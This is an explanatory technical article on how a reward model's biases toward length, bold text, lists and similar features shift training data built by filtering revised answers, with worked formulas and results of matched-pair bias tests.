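# How a reward model's biases pass into training data built from filtered revisions

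## How revised answers are scored, kept and used for training

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then train it on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, so that it replies to questions the way an assistant should. Writing good examples by hand is slow and expensive, so developers can have a language model produce them instead. The model answers a question, criticizes the answer and rewrites it. A separate program, the reward model, scores each rewrite. The developer keeps the high-scoring rewrites as training data and discards the rest.

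The score is the weak point of this process because a reward model only approximates human judgment. It can overrate long answers, confident wording, bulleted lists or refusals, for example. A filter that uses these scores then keeps too many answers of the favored kind, and the next model learns from them. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that train models with written feedback, lists filter quality among the challenges at the training stage.

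### One prompt through the pipeline

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives a short example of the first steps. A user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. The researchers then ask the same model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it writes that getting into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and is possibly illegal. Next, they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the two-sentence revision, the model calls the hack an invasion of privacy, strongly advises against it and mentions legal trouble.

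In a pipeline with a filter, the developer runs the rewriting step several times. A language model's output is partly random, so each run produces a different revision. These revisions form the candidate pool. Suppose the pool for the wifi question holds four revisions. Revision A is the one just described; the other three and all the scores are made up for illustration.

| Revision | Text | Score |
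|---|---|---|
| A | The two sentences described above | 1.1 |
| B | The same, plus a suggestion to ask the neighbor for a guest password | 2.0 |
| C | A bare refusal to answer | 0.3 |
| D | The same as A, plus three sentences on why privacy matters in general | 1.6 |

The developer needs a rule for which answers to keep. One common choice is to keep only the top scorer, here B. Another is to keep every answer that reaches a fixed pass mark. With a mark of 1.5, B and D are kept and A is dropped, although D contains nothing useful that A lacks. One such case does no harm, but over a hundred thousand prompts, the same preference for padding would give the kept set a different average length from the pool.

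In the last step, fine-tuning, the developer discards the first answer, the critique and the score, and pairs each surviving revision with the original question. Training then makes the model more likely to give those revisions as direct replies. It does this by lowering the sum of −log π(y | x) over the kept set, where x is a prompt, y is a kept revision, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y as a reply to x. The formula doesn't include the score, so B, which scored 2.0, and D, which scored 1.6, count equally. The reward model affects the training only by determining which revisions are kept.

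### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model (Bai and colleagues call it a preference model) is usually a language model with a modified output, so that it returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. Its training data are comparisons. A person, or sometimes another language model, looks at two answers to one prompt and picks the better. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests:

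P(A beats B | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the reward model's scores for them, exp is the exponential function, and P(A beats B | x) is the predicted probability that the rater prefers A. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2024) is one of many papers that start from a reward model of this type.

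The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so equal scores mean an even chance. In the table, the gap of 0.5 between D and A means that raters would be expected to choose the padded answer about 62% of the time, and the gap of 1.7 between B and C gives about 85%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these predictions, so a pass mark of 1.5 is meaningful only for the reward model it was chosen for.

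The comparisons record which answer won but not why, so any feature that tends to accompany winning will help the reward model predict the winner, even if it didn't make the answer better. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used NVIDIA's data to train a reward model to tell good edits of an answer from bad ones. The good edits lengthened the original by 32.5 characters on average, while the bad ones shortened it by 122.1. Wang and colleagues think annotators cut text in the bad edits partly because deleting is easier than writing. Lengths varied a great deal around both averages, so length is a weak cue. A reward model that learned to favor longer edits would still probably gain a little accuracy on these pairs, but for a reason that has more to do with the annotators' effort than with the value of length.

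A reward model is biased when it scores a feature higher or lower than the feature's contribution to the answer's quality warrants. For example, longer answers are sometimes better because they cover more, and a reward model that scores them higher for that coverage is not biased.

Several of the systems below use a cheaper scorer, a language-model judge, which isn't trained on comparisons for the task. The developer gives a general-purpose model the answers and prompts it to judge them. Judges have biases too, but findings about them may not hold for reward models.

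### Where the method came from

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) introduced a method for learning from rewrites. A person comments on a model's answer, a language model writes refinements that take the comment into account, and the researchers fine-tune on the refinement closest in meaning to the comment. They measure closeness by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

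In the same year, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI models write the critiques as well, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. In one of their examples, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique objects that the setting is a video game, and the refinement adds that the game is Minecraft. The filter in this work acted on the critiques. The larger models improved their answers more when the researchers sampled many critiques and used a good one.

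*Constitutional AI* followed in December 2022, and later writers often cite it as the model for the whole approach, but its supervised stage had no reward-model filter. Bai and colleagues took 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and generated four successive revisions for each, guided by principles drawn at random from a list of 16. They then fine-tuned on the revisions. (The paper's overview mentions only the final revision of each chain, while the method section mentions all four.) They used reward models to evaluate the revisions, not to select training data. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while pure helpfulness scores fell. In a second stage, they trained against a reward model by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts and the scores directly guide its updates, without a filtered dataset in between.

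*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest example of selection by score before fine-tuning. The paper named the 2022 method Imitation learning from Language Feedback and replaced its selector. A person wrote feedback on a first summary of a Reddit post, and a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family wrote five refinements. The researchers then asked the same model whether each refinement incorporated the feedback, and used the probability of "Yes", averaged over five wordings of the question, as the score. The highest-scoring refinement went into the training set. Their derivation starts by weighting each refinement in proportion to exp(βR), where R is the score and β is a constant, and then lets β grow until only the best refinement counts.

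The paper's pseudocode labels this scorer a reward model, but it is a judge in the sense above. Human evaluators preferred its pick to a random refinement only 56% of the time, compared with 48% for the 2022 selector's pick and 65% for the longest refinement. Longer summaries may have covered more of the post, or the evaluators may have liked length for its own sake, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

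Wang and colleagues come closest to running the full pipeline with a trained reward model. In their system, one model drafts answers, a second writes feedback, a third edits the drafts, and a selector picks the best edited version. The selector was a reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, in most of their tests and a newer selection model in the last one. They ran the system at its best setting on about 22,600 prompts and fine-tuned three models on the output.

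### The reviser and the filter

A feature can enter the kept set because the reviser wrote it into most of the candidates, or because the filter was more likely to keep candidates that had it. Only the second cause is the reward model's bias, but the two are easy to confuse because the finished data look the same either way.

Revision alone can make answers much longer. Wang and colleagues had one NVIDIA model write feedback on its own answers and then edit them, without using a reward model to choose among the results. The average answer on a standard set of test conversations grew from 2,200 to 3,587 characters. The model's feedback was four to five times as long as that of their specially trained feedback model and often included requests for more detail. Someone who saw only the final answers might well have attributed the added length to a reward model, since such pipelines usually end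 with one.

Filters can also limit a feature such as length. In *Refine-n-Judge*, Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025) had a language model refine an answer repeatedly and judge after each step whether the new version was better. The process stopped at the first version the judge did not prefer, and the last accepted answer was used for fine-tuning. In the paper's example of refinement without a judge, the text grows wordier with each pass. With the judge, whose criteria included conciseness, the chain ended earlier. When the starting answers were deliberately verbose, the full process cut length by 52%. These results come from a judge with particular instructions, and a reward model that scores longer answers higher could have the opposite effect.

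Comparing the first draft, a randomly chosen revision and the top-scoring revision separates the reviser's influence from the filter's. Changes from the draft to the random revision come from the reviser, and any further change in the top-scoring revision comes from the filter. When Scheurer and colleagues made this comparison for the overall quality of summaries, human evaluators preferred the random revision to the first draft 63.9% of the time and the top-scoring revision to the first draft 69.1% of the time, so most of the gain came from rewriting. The same comparison works for length or the rate of refusals.

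This design requires a truly random revision. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) uses a similar design for creative and marketing texts. A reward model for writing quality scores 20 candidate edits per draft, and experts rank the draft, a random edit and the best-scoring edit. But the researchers drew the random edit after removing every candidate that scored below the draft, so even the random edit reflects some filtering.

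Another approach is to remove the scorer and leave the reviser unchanged. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *ARIES*, built one version of their training data with a reward model, which marked the best and worst of four successive answers. They built another with a fixed rule that always took the last answer as the better and the first as the worse. They used the data for preference training, in which a model learns from good and bad answers side by side, so the results do not transfer directly to fine-tuning on a kept set, although the design would. One can also restrict the reviser. The editing prompt in *EnGRICH* (2026) permits only the changes that the critique orders, and it includes the instructions "Do not improve style. Do not add information."

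The reviser's effects are harder to separate from the reward model's when a reward model helped to train the reviser. The model that wrote the revisions in *Constitutional AI* had already gone through reinforcement learning on human preferences for helpfulness, and Wang and colleagues also trained their editing model against a reward model. Such a reviser may carry an older reward model's bias into the pool of revisions before filtering, and comparing the pool with the kept set will not detect that bias.

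### Selection shift, carry-over and amplification

Three quantities keep these effects apart. The selection shift is the difference in a feature's rate, or its average, between the kept set and the candidate pool. Carry-over is the part of that shift that reappears in the fine-tuned model's own answers. Amplification, in the strict sense, means that the feature is more common in the fine-tuned model's answers than in the kept set from which it learned. An invented example, with the share of answers that contain a bulleted list:

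| Set of answers | Share with a list |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% |
| Candidate pool | 30% |
| Kept set | 45% |
| Model fine-tuned on the kept set | 40% |
| Model fine-tuned on a random sample of the pool | 27% |

The reviser added 20 points, and the filter added another 15, the selection shift. Measuring the carry-over requires the last row, because a model fine-tuned on unfiltered revisions would also have picked up lists. The two fine-tuned models differ by 13 points, so 13 of the filter's 15 points carried over. This is not amplification in the strict sense, since 40% is below 45%.

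All of this requires the rejected revisions, which many pipelines don't keep. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit that saves every rejected sample to a file with the reason for its rejection. Such a file makes the selection shift simple to compute.

Many papers would still say that the model in the table amplified the use of lists, because it rose from 10% to 40%. This is the loose sense of amplification, which covers any rise over the starting model. *Instructed to Bias* (2023), for example, compares instruction-tuned models with their untuned counterparts, such as Mistral-Instruct with Mistral, and attributes "bias amplification" to the tuning when the tuned model scores higher on tests of human-like reasoning errors. The strict sense is older and comes from image recognition. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024),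 a survey, traces it to Zhao and colleagues and defines it as a model's bias relative to the bias in its training data. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) uses the same baseline and found that the effect varied with the model's capacity and over the course of training.

The two senses call for different remedies. If a model has gone beyond its data, the training step needs attention, and a better filter will solve only part of the problem. If it has copied skewed data, or fallen a little short of them, the filter or the reviser needs changing. Comparing the model before and after training isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned, went from an average of 1,320 characters per answer to 3,380. That is amplification in the loose sense. To tell whether it is also amplification in the strict sense, we would need to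 know how long answers to the same test questions would have been in the kept set. To tell how much of the rise was due to the selector, we would need to know the length of the edited answers it rejected.

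## What selecting by score does to a feature the score favors

When a reward model favors a feature, simple arithmetic gives the expected shift in that feature from selecting by score. The mathematics of the training step requires stronger assumptions.

### Features that an answer has or lacks

Take a bulleted list as the feature. Let p be the share of candidates that contain one, a₁ the share of those candidates that pass the filter, and a₀ the share of list-free candidates that pass. The kept set then contains lists and list-free answers in the proportion p·a₁ to (1 − p)·a₀, which we can write as odds:

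odds in the kept set = p/(1 − p) × a₁/a₀

Selection multiplies the feature's odds by the ratio of the acceptance rate for revisions with the feature to the rate for those without it. For example, suppose 40% of revisions contain a list, and 70% of those pass, compared with 50% of those without one. Of every 100 revisions, 28 pass with a list and 30 pass without one, so lists appear in 28/58 of the kept set, or about 48%. The odds rise from 0.67 to 0.93, a factor of 1.4, and the selection shift is 8 percentage points.

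Acceptance rates of 7% and 5% would give the same result, since only the ratio matters. But raising the pass mark usually changes the ratio too. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, rates of 70% and 50% mean that answers with lists score about half a standard deviation higher on average. If the same reward model is used with a pass mark that only 5% of the list-free answers reach, about 13% of the answers with lists still pass. The ratio is then 2.6, and answers with lists make up 64% of the kept set.

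The effect also depends on the feature's starting share. A ratio of 1.4 raises a feature from 40% to 48%, but from 1% to only 1.4%. If the reviser rarely writes a feature, one round of filtering cannot make it common unless the ratio is very large.

Some of the shift may reflect quality, since lists do make some answers clearer. If careful human reviewers passed 60% of the answers with lists and 50% of the others, 44% of the answers they kept would have lists. About half of the 8-point shift would then reflect quality, and the other half would come from the reward model's bias. The formula cannot separate the two without an outside measure of quality.

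A pass mark does not change the relative proportions of the answers above it. Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the accepted answers are exact samples from the original model's distribution, conditional on passing.

### Features that come in degrees

Length needs a different calculation. Suppose that the developer draws n revisions of an answer and keeps the highest scorer (best-of-n). Suppose also that length and score are jointly normal across the revisions for a given prompt, meaning that each follows a bell curve and that average length rises in a straight line with score. Let σ be the standard deviation of length and ρ its correlation with the score. An answer that scores z standard deviations above average is then ρσz longer than average. The top scorer of n lies on average eₙ standard deviations above the mean, where eₙ is the expected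 maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. So:

shift in average length = ρ × σ × eₙ

Take revisions that average 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), with a standard deviation of 60 and a correlation of 0.4:

| Revisions per prompt | eₙ | Average length of the kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 tokens |
| 4 | 1.03 | 225 tokens |
| 10 | 1.54 | 237 tokens |
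| 16 | 1.77 | 242 tokens |
| 30 | 2.04 | 249 tokens |
| 64 | 2.34 | 256 tokens |

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. In that range, tripling the number of draws adds only 12 tokens to the shift.

These figures are approximate because real answer lengths are skewed, with a few very long answers, and a reward model may favor length only up to a point. The approximation matters most for large n, where the selected answers come from the extreme top of the score distribution. The correlation must be measured among answers to the same prompt, because pooling all prompts would mix in the differences in length that come from some questions needing longer answers than others.

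Best-of-n also has an exact formula, which doesn't assume a bell curve. Let F(y) be the share of the pool that scores below answer y, and assume no two answers tie. Dai and Du show that selection multiplies the probability of y by n·F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, since the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. With n = 4, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as common and the median answer half as common. These changes depend only on how the answers rank, so doubling every score wouldn't affect them.

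Researchers often summarize the effect of best-of-n with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be far smaller. Even where the formula is exact, it depends only on n. A reward model that strongly favors length would produce the same figure as one that gives length no weight, so the divergence from the pool does not measure bias.

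### A random choice weighted by score

Best-of-n always takes the top scorer. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyzed a looser kind of selection. Their motivating case was image generators, where users see several pictures and choose one to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures find their way into later training data. In their model, the generator draws K samples independently, and sample k wins with probability

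exp(r(xₖ)) / [exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_K))]

where r is the reward. With K = 2, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) applies the same rule to language models, with every score divided by a constant λ. As λ approaches zero the rule turns into ordinary best-of-n, and for very large λ it becomes a random pick.

Ferbach and colleagues then assume that the next model copies the winners' distribution perfectly. If pₜ(x) is the probability (or, for images, the density) of x in round t, then

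pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × H(x), where H(x) = E[ K·exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_{K−1}))) ]

The average E is over K − 1 other samples drawn from the current model. H(x) is K times the chance that x is chosen over them. That chance is below 1, so one round can make a sample at most K times as common, which limits the effect of selection when K is small.

As K grows, the formula approaches a simpler one:

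pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]

As the number of candidates, n, grows, the distribution of selected samples approaches a limit in which each sample's original probability is multiplied by the exponential of its reward, then rescaled so that the total stays 1. The odds formula is a special case of this limit. Suppose that a list adds 0.34 to an answer's reward and nothing else affects the reward. Since exp(0.34) is about 1.4, the limit multiplies the odds of a list by 1.4, and a pool with 40% lists again gives 48%. The result is 46% with four candidates per choice and 44% with two. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between the distribution for n candidates and the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

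The next result concerns growth. Ferbach and colleagues assume that the reward has a ceiling r*, and that the first model has some chance of producing samples arbitrarily close to it. They then prove that

Eₜ₊₁[exp(r)] ≥ Eₜ[exp(r)] + (K − 1)/K × Varₜ[exp(r)] / exp(r*)

The average of exp(r) therefore rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. This guaranteed rise is larger when samples differ widely in reward, and selection changes nothing when they all have the same reward. In the list example with K = 4, the average starts at 1.16 and rises by 0.024, compared with a guaranteed rise of 0.021.

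Over many rounds, the average reward approaches its maximum and its variance falls to zero. If the first model gives the top reward level a positive probability, the process converges to that model's own distribution restricted to top-reward samples. A small bias can therefore lead to the same endpoint as a large one. Where answers are otherwise equal, a preference that multiplies the odds of a list by 1.01 per round eventually puts a list in every answer, as a preference that multiplies them by 1.4 does, but it takes about 34 times as many rounds.

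Ferbach and colleagues also connect repeated selection to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The standard method maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, so a smaller β lets the model move further from where it started. The optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. In the large-K limit, each round of selection multiplies the starting probability by another factor of exp(r), so t rounds multiply it by exp(t·r). The two results match when β = 1/t. Three rounds of filtering and perfect copying therefore produce the same distribution as optimal reinforcement learning with β = 1/3, although the fine-tuning itself uses no scores. Dai and Du derive a similar equivalence for a single round of best-of-n, with β = 1/(n − 1) and the logarithm of F(y) as the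 reward.

This equivalence applies to ideal solutions. In practice, reinforcement learning stops short of the optimum and fine-tuning copies its training data imperfectly. The proofs also use the same reward function in every round and don't include prompts, so for a language model we would have to apply them to each prompt separately.

Including data from a fixed source in each round, such as human-written text or the first model's output, can limit how far the model drifts. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) then stays above its starting value from the first round on, while the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the source. The proof of the KL bound requires the selected data to make up less than 1/K of the mixture, which is under a quarter for K = 4. The list example suggests that larger shares can be stable too. If half of every training set comes from the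 original pool, with its 40% lists, and half from answers selected in the large-K limit, the share of lists levels off at about 48%. Ferbach and colleagues also found that training on small images stayed stable when they mixed in real data.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) describes a similar drift in a statistical model where a verifier filters synthetic data. Filtering helps at first because it removes noise. In the long run, the estimate converges to the verifier's "knowledge center", which differs from the true value if the verifier is biased. The theory covers statistical estimation, and the paper leaves large language models to future work.

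### From the kept set to the model

Perfect copying is a useful baseline because the loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the model gives each answer the same probability as the kept set does. In the list example, a perfect copy would use lists in 48% of its replies to the training prompts. It would reproduce the whole shift caused by selection, but would not amplify it in the strict sense.

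Now let the copy write the next candidate pool, and filter again with the same ratio of acceptance rates:

| Round | Lists in the pool | Lists in the kept set and the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 48% |
| 2 | 48% | 57% |
| 3 | 57% | 65% |

After ten rounds the share would be 95%. The model never uses lists more often than the data it learned from, but by the third round it uses them far more often than the first kept set did, so anyone comparing the two would see amplification. The growth comes from repeated filtering. Without a filter, a model that copied its data perfectly would stay at 48%.

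Length behaves the same way. The best of four best-of-4 winners is the best of all 16 answers, so two rounds of best-of-4 with perfect copying are equivalent to one round of best-of-16. The average length rises from 200 tokens to 225 after the first round and 242 after the second. Several rounds of mild selection may therefore amount to as much selection as one strict round. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), an overview, says the most important issue with this kind of training is collapse around patterns "that the scorer loves". It argues that discarding bad answers makes this worse, since the model never learns what was wrong with them and needs more rounds to improve.

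In a revision pipeline, this compounding depends on which reviser writes the next pool. If the developer reuses the original reviser, and that reviser ignores the draft's formatting, the share of lists in the pool returns to 40% each time.

Even in a single round, a model can exaggerate a pattern in its training data because of how it generates output. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives an example with photographs of health workers who could equally be doctors or nurses, where two-thirds of the training labels are "nurse". A model that samples from the probabilities it learned labels two-thirds of new photographs "nurse", while a model that learned the same probabilities but always gives its most probable label labels them all "nurse".

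A milder form of this choice arises with language models. Developers often sample from them at a low temperature, which makes likely words even likelier. Suppose one early word determines whether a response contains a list, and a lower temperature squares the odds. A prompt that would have produced a list 80% of the time now produces one 94% of the time, while a 20% chance falls to 6%. Lowering the temperature therefore amplifies a favored feature only on prompts where the feature is already more likely than not. In the example, it would slightly reduce the use of lists in the first round, when every prompt has a 48% chance of producing one, but increase it by the second round, when the chance is 57%.

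The feature may also spread to prompts unlike those in the kept set. A model fine-tuned on how-to questions might start to use lists in condolence messages. We can't predict this by assuming perfect copying, because the kept set has no condolence messages. Taori and Hashimoto's theory doesn't cover this case either, since it assumes that the mix of inputs stays fixed. We can find out how far a habit spreads only by running experiments.

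### Which prompts survive the filter

The calculations so far hold the set of prompts fixed. Using a single pass mark for all prompts also changes that set, because some prompts have many answers above the mark, while others have none and drop out. Dai and Du note that when a developer draws the same number of answers for every prompt and pools the accepted ones, each prompt's weight in training is proportional to its pass rate.

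This problem is worse because reward-model training doesn't ensure that scores are comparable across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that the Bradley-Terry likelihood doesn't change when a constant is added to all of a prompt's scores, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Training on comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore cannot determine whether a perfect answer to "When did the war end?" should score above or below a mediocre travel plan. *RAFT* (2023), which introduced a method for fine-tuning on top-ranked samples, calls comparisons across prompts "meaningless" for this reason and mainly ranks answers within each prompt.

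Scores may also differ widely between prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models the scores for each prompt as a bell curve with its own mean, and shows that under this assumption, answers to different prompts differ more in score, on average, than answers to the same prompt. It therefore argues that annotators should compare answers across prompts, which would also give the reward model some basis for a common scale.

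Using the same pass mark for every prompt can reduce the share of short answers in the training data, as an invented example shows. Half of the prompts have short correct answers, such as a date or "nobody knows yet", and half need an explanation. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 on every prompt, but they average 0.5 on the short-answer prompts and 1.5 on the others. With a pass mark of 1.5, 16% of the short answers and 50% of the explanations pass. If the developer draws four revisions per prompt, half of the short-answer prompts have no revision that passes, compared with 6% of the explanation prompts. Filtering reduces short answers from half of the revisions to 24%.

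If the short answers average 40 tokens and the explanations 300, the overall average rises from 170 tokens in the pool to 237 in the kept set, even if the reward model has no preference for length within any prompt. Comparing kept and rejected revisions of the same prompt is necessary to distinguish this effect from a preference for longer answers. The two also affect training differently. With this effect alone, a model that reproduced the kept set perfectly would still give short answers to the short-answer prompts that survived. For the prompts that dropped out, it would have to generalize from data in which explanations are three times as common as short answers.

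Hedged answers are at risk in the same way. When someone asks whether a symptom is serious, the right reply may be that it depends on an examination. If the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, every good revision may fall below the pass mark, and the kept set will then lack examples of when to hedge. If some answers to such a prompt do pass, they may be the wrong ones. A pass mark that is moderate for most prompts is strict for a low-scoring prompt, and a stricter mark increases the ratio between the acceptance rates of answers with the favored feature and answers without it. In this example, with bell-shaped scores, the same preference multiplies the odds of the favored feature by 1.4 on an explanation prompt and by 2 on a short-answer prompt.

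Good evidence that filters remove prompts comes from mathematics, where the filter checks answers against a known solution and no reward model is involved. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, examined part of MetaMathQA, a dataset of model-written solutions that had passed such a check. It contained no new solution for 51.1% of the hardest training problems. The hardest level was the largest in the original problem set but supplied only 10.5% of the filtered solutions. The filter was accurate, and the imbalance arose because every problem had received the same number of attempts. Tong and colleagues therefore kept sampling on the hard problems until they had enough correct solutions. That makes sense when correct solutions are rare. If the filter were a biased reward model, extra sampling would restore the missing prompts, but with answers that the reward model overrates.

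Evidence from general chat data is less direct. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, labeled two large public fine-tuning datasets, Tulu and SmolTalk, with automatic quality ratings. In single-turn conversations, poorly worded questions tended to have lower-scoring answers, so a cut-off on the answer's score also removes vague questions. Djuhera and colleagues then built a training set of about 80,000 examples by requiring both an excellent prompt and a high-scoring answer. A Llama model trained on it scored over 2% lower on a test of instruction-following than one trained on a 100,000-example sample of Tulu, and clearly worse on coding. The smaller dataset and the prompt requirement may each explain part of the loss, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the answer scores.

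Keeping the best answer to each prompt ensures that no prompt is lost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares this rule with keeping the highest scores overall, using a table of scores for five prompts with four answers each. The five highest scores overall include two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored 0.6. Keeping the best answer per prompt includes that 0.6 but drops a 0.7 from the third prompt. If scores are comparable across prompts, the developer has accepted a worse answer in order to cover every prompt, but if they aren't, the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 has no meaning.

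## Controlled tests for length and formatting bias in reward models

The calculations above take the reward model's preference for a feature as given. To measure that preference, researchers compare the scores of two versions of the same answer that differ, as far as possible, only in that feature. Comparing ordinary long and short answers wouldn't isolate a preference for length, because a long answer often contains more information as well. These tests examine the reward model alone, before anyone uses it to filter revisions or train a model.

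### The matched-pair test

The researcher takes an answer, adds or removes a feature, and has the reward model score both versions. The win rate is the share of these pairs in which the version with the feature scores higher. If the feature adds nothing to quality, an unbiased reward model should have a win rate of about 50%. If the feature might improve quality, it is better to compare the win rate with how often people choose the version with the feature.

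A win rate measures how consistently a reward model prefers one version of an answer, but not how strongly. Suppose one reward model always adds 0.1 standard deviations to the score of an answer with bold text, and another always adds 0.5. Bold text has a 100% win rate over equally good plain text with both. If half of the plain answers reach the pass mark, the first reward model passes 54% of equally good answers with bold text and the second passes 69%. To predict the selection shift, a developer therefore needs the score gap relative to the spread of scores among revisions of the same answer. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, define formatting bias by this kind of gap, the score of the formatted version minus that of the plain one.

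Formatting is the easiest feature to isolate. Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown, the markup that produces bold text, headings and lists, and then delete the markup without rewording anything. They checked automatically that no markup remained, and read 50 random pairs to confirm that the content had not changed.

Length is harder to isolate because extra words nearly always add some meaning. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) told a model to lengthen each answer but change nothing else. In their example, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that mentions jogging and cycling, recommends 30 minutes a day and replaces "reduces stress" with a phrase about cortisol. The longer version also contains more information and jargon, so a preference for it is not purely a preference for length.

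Rewriting can also correct a clumsy phrase or introduce a mistake. If only one version of a pair has been rewritten, the effect of such changes may look like a preference for the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote every answer to add the feature, rewrote the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites, ignoring the original. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem statistically by estimating the changes that different kinds of rewrite have in common and separating them from the effects of length, confidence and other named features.

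### Bold text, lists, emojis and links in 2024 models

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested seven scoring systems then in use. They had seven open models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, answer prompts from real user conversations. They selected answers that contained a pattern, such as bold text, and removed it to make 200 matched pairs per pattern. The table shows how often each system preferred the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win.

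| System | Type | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | Reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | Reward model | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | Scores derived from a chat model's probabilities | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 58% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | Compares two answers | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.75% |
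| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | Compares two answers | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 75% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Language-model judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% |

With 200 pairs, chance can move a win rate about 7 points from 50%, so ArmoRM shows no clear preference for or against lists or emojis. Zephyr's figure for lists is unreliable because a more detailed table in the same paper gives 82%.

All three reward models favored bold text, but they differed on the other patterns. FsfairX gave the version with emojis the lower score in 85% of pairs, and ArmoRM usually scored versions with links lower, while the other two scored them higher. A developer therefore can't assume that similar reward models share the same preferences. For example, OffsetBias is FsfairX with further training against other biases, and its preference for lists was stronger.

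The edit in this test always removes the pattern. If removing a list leaves a cramped paragraph, or removing a link deletes a useful source, the reward model may be right to prefer the original. Bold text largely avoids this problem, because removing it leaves every word in place. The high win rates for bold are therefore the best evidence in the table that the reward model prefers formatting itself.

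A preference that shows up between two versions of one answer might still be too weak to affect a choice between different answers. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which it did affect that choice, both with GPT-4 as the judge. In one, a user asks how long a shadow a 60-meter building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers give the correct length, about 148.5 meters, and GPT-4 preferred the slightly more rigorous one. When the researchers added bold text to the other answer, GPT-4 switched to that one.

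### Five features compared with human choices

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people as well as with the 50% mark. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. By vagueness they mean touching on many aspects of a topic without detailing any. For each feature they collected 100 questions and had GPT-4o write the answers and both rewrites.

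Four reward models scored the pairs. They were built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and trained on the same collection of comparisons. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. These judges were paid online workers, except for the vagueness pairs, which used questions about language-processing research and were judged by three of the paper's authors.

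The reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, the longer version in 60.1%, the vaguer version in about 61%, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%. People chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did, but they chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time and the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. Compared with people, the reward models are biased toward length and jargon but show little bias toward structure. Comparing them with a 50% baseline instead would make structure look like the worst bias and jargon look harmless.

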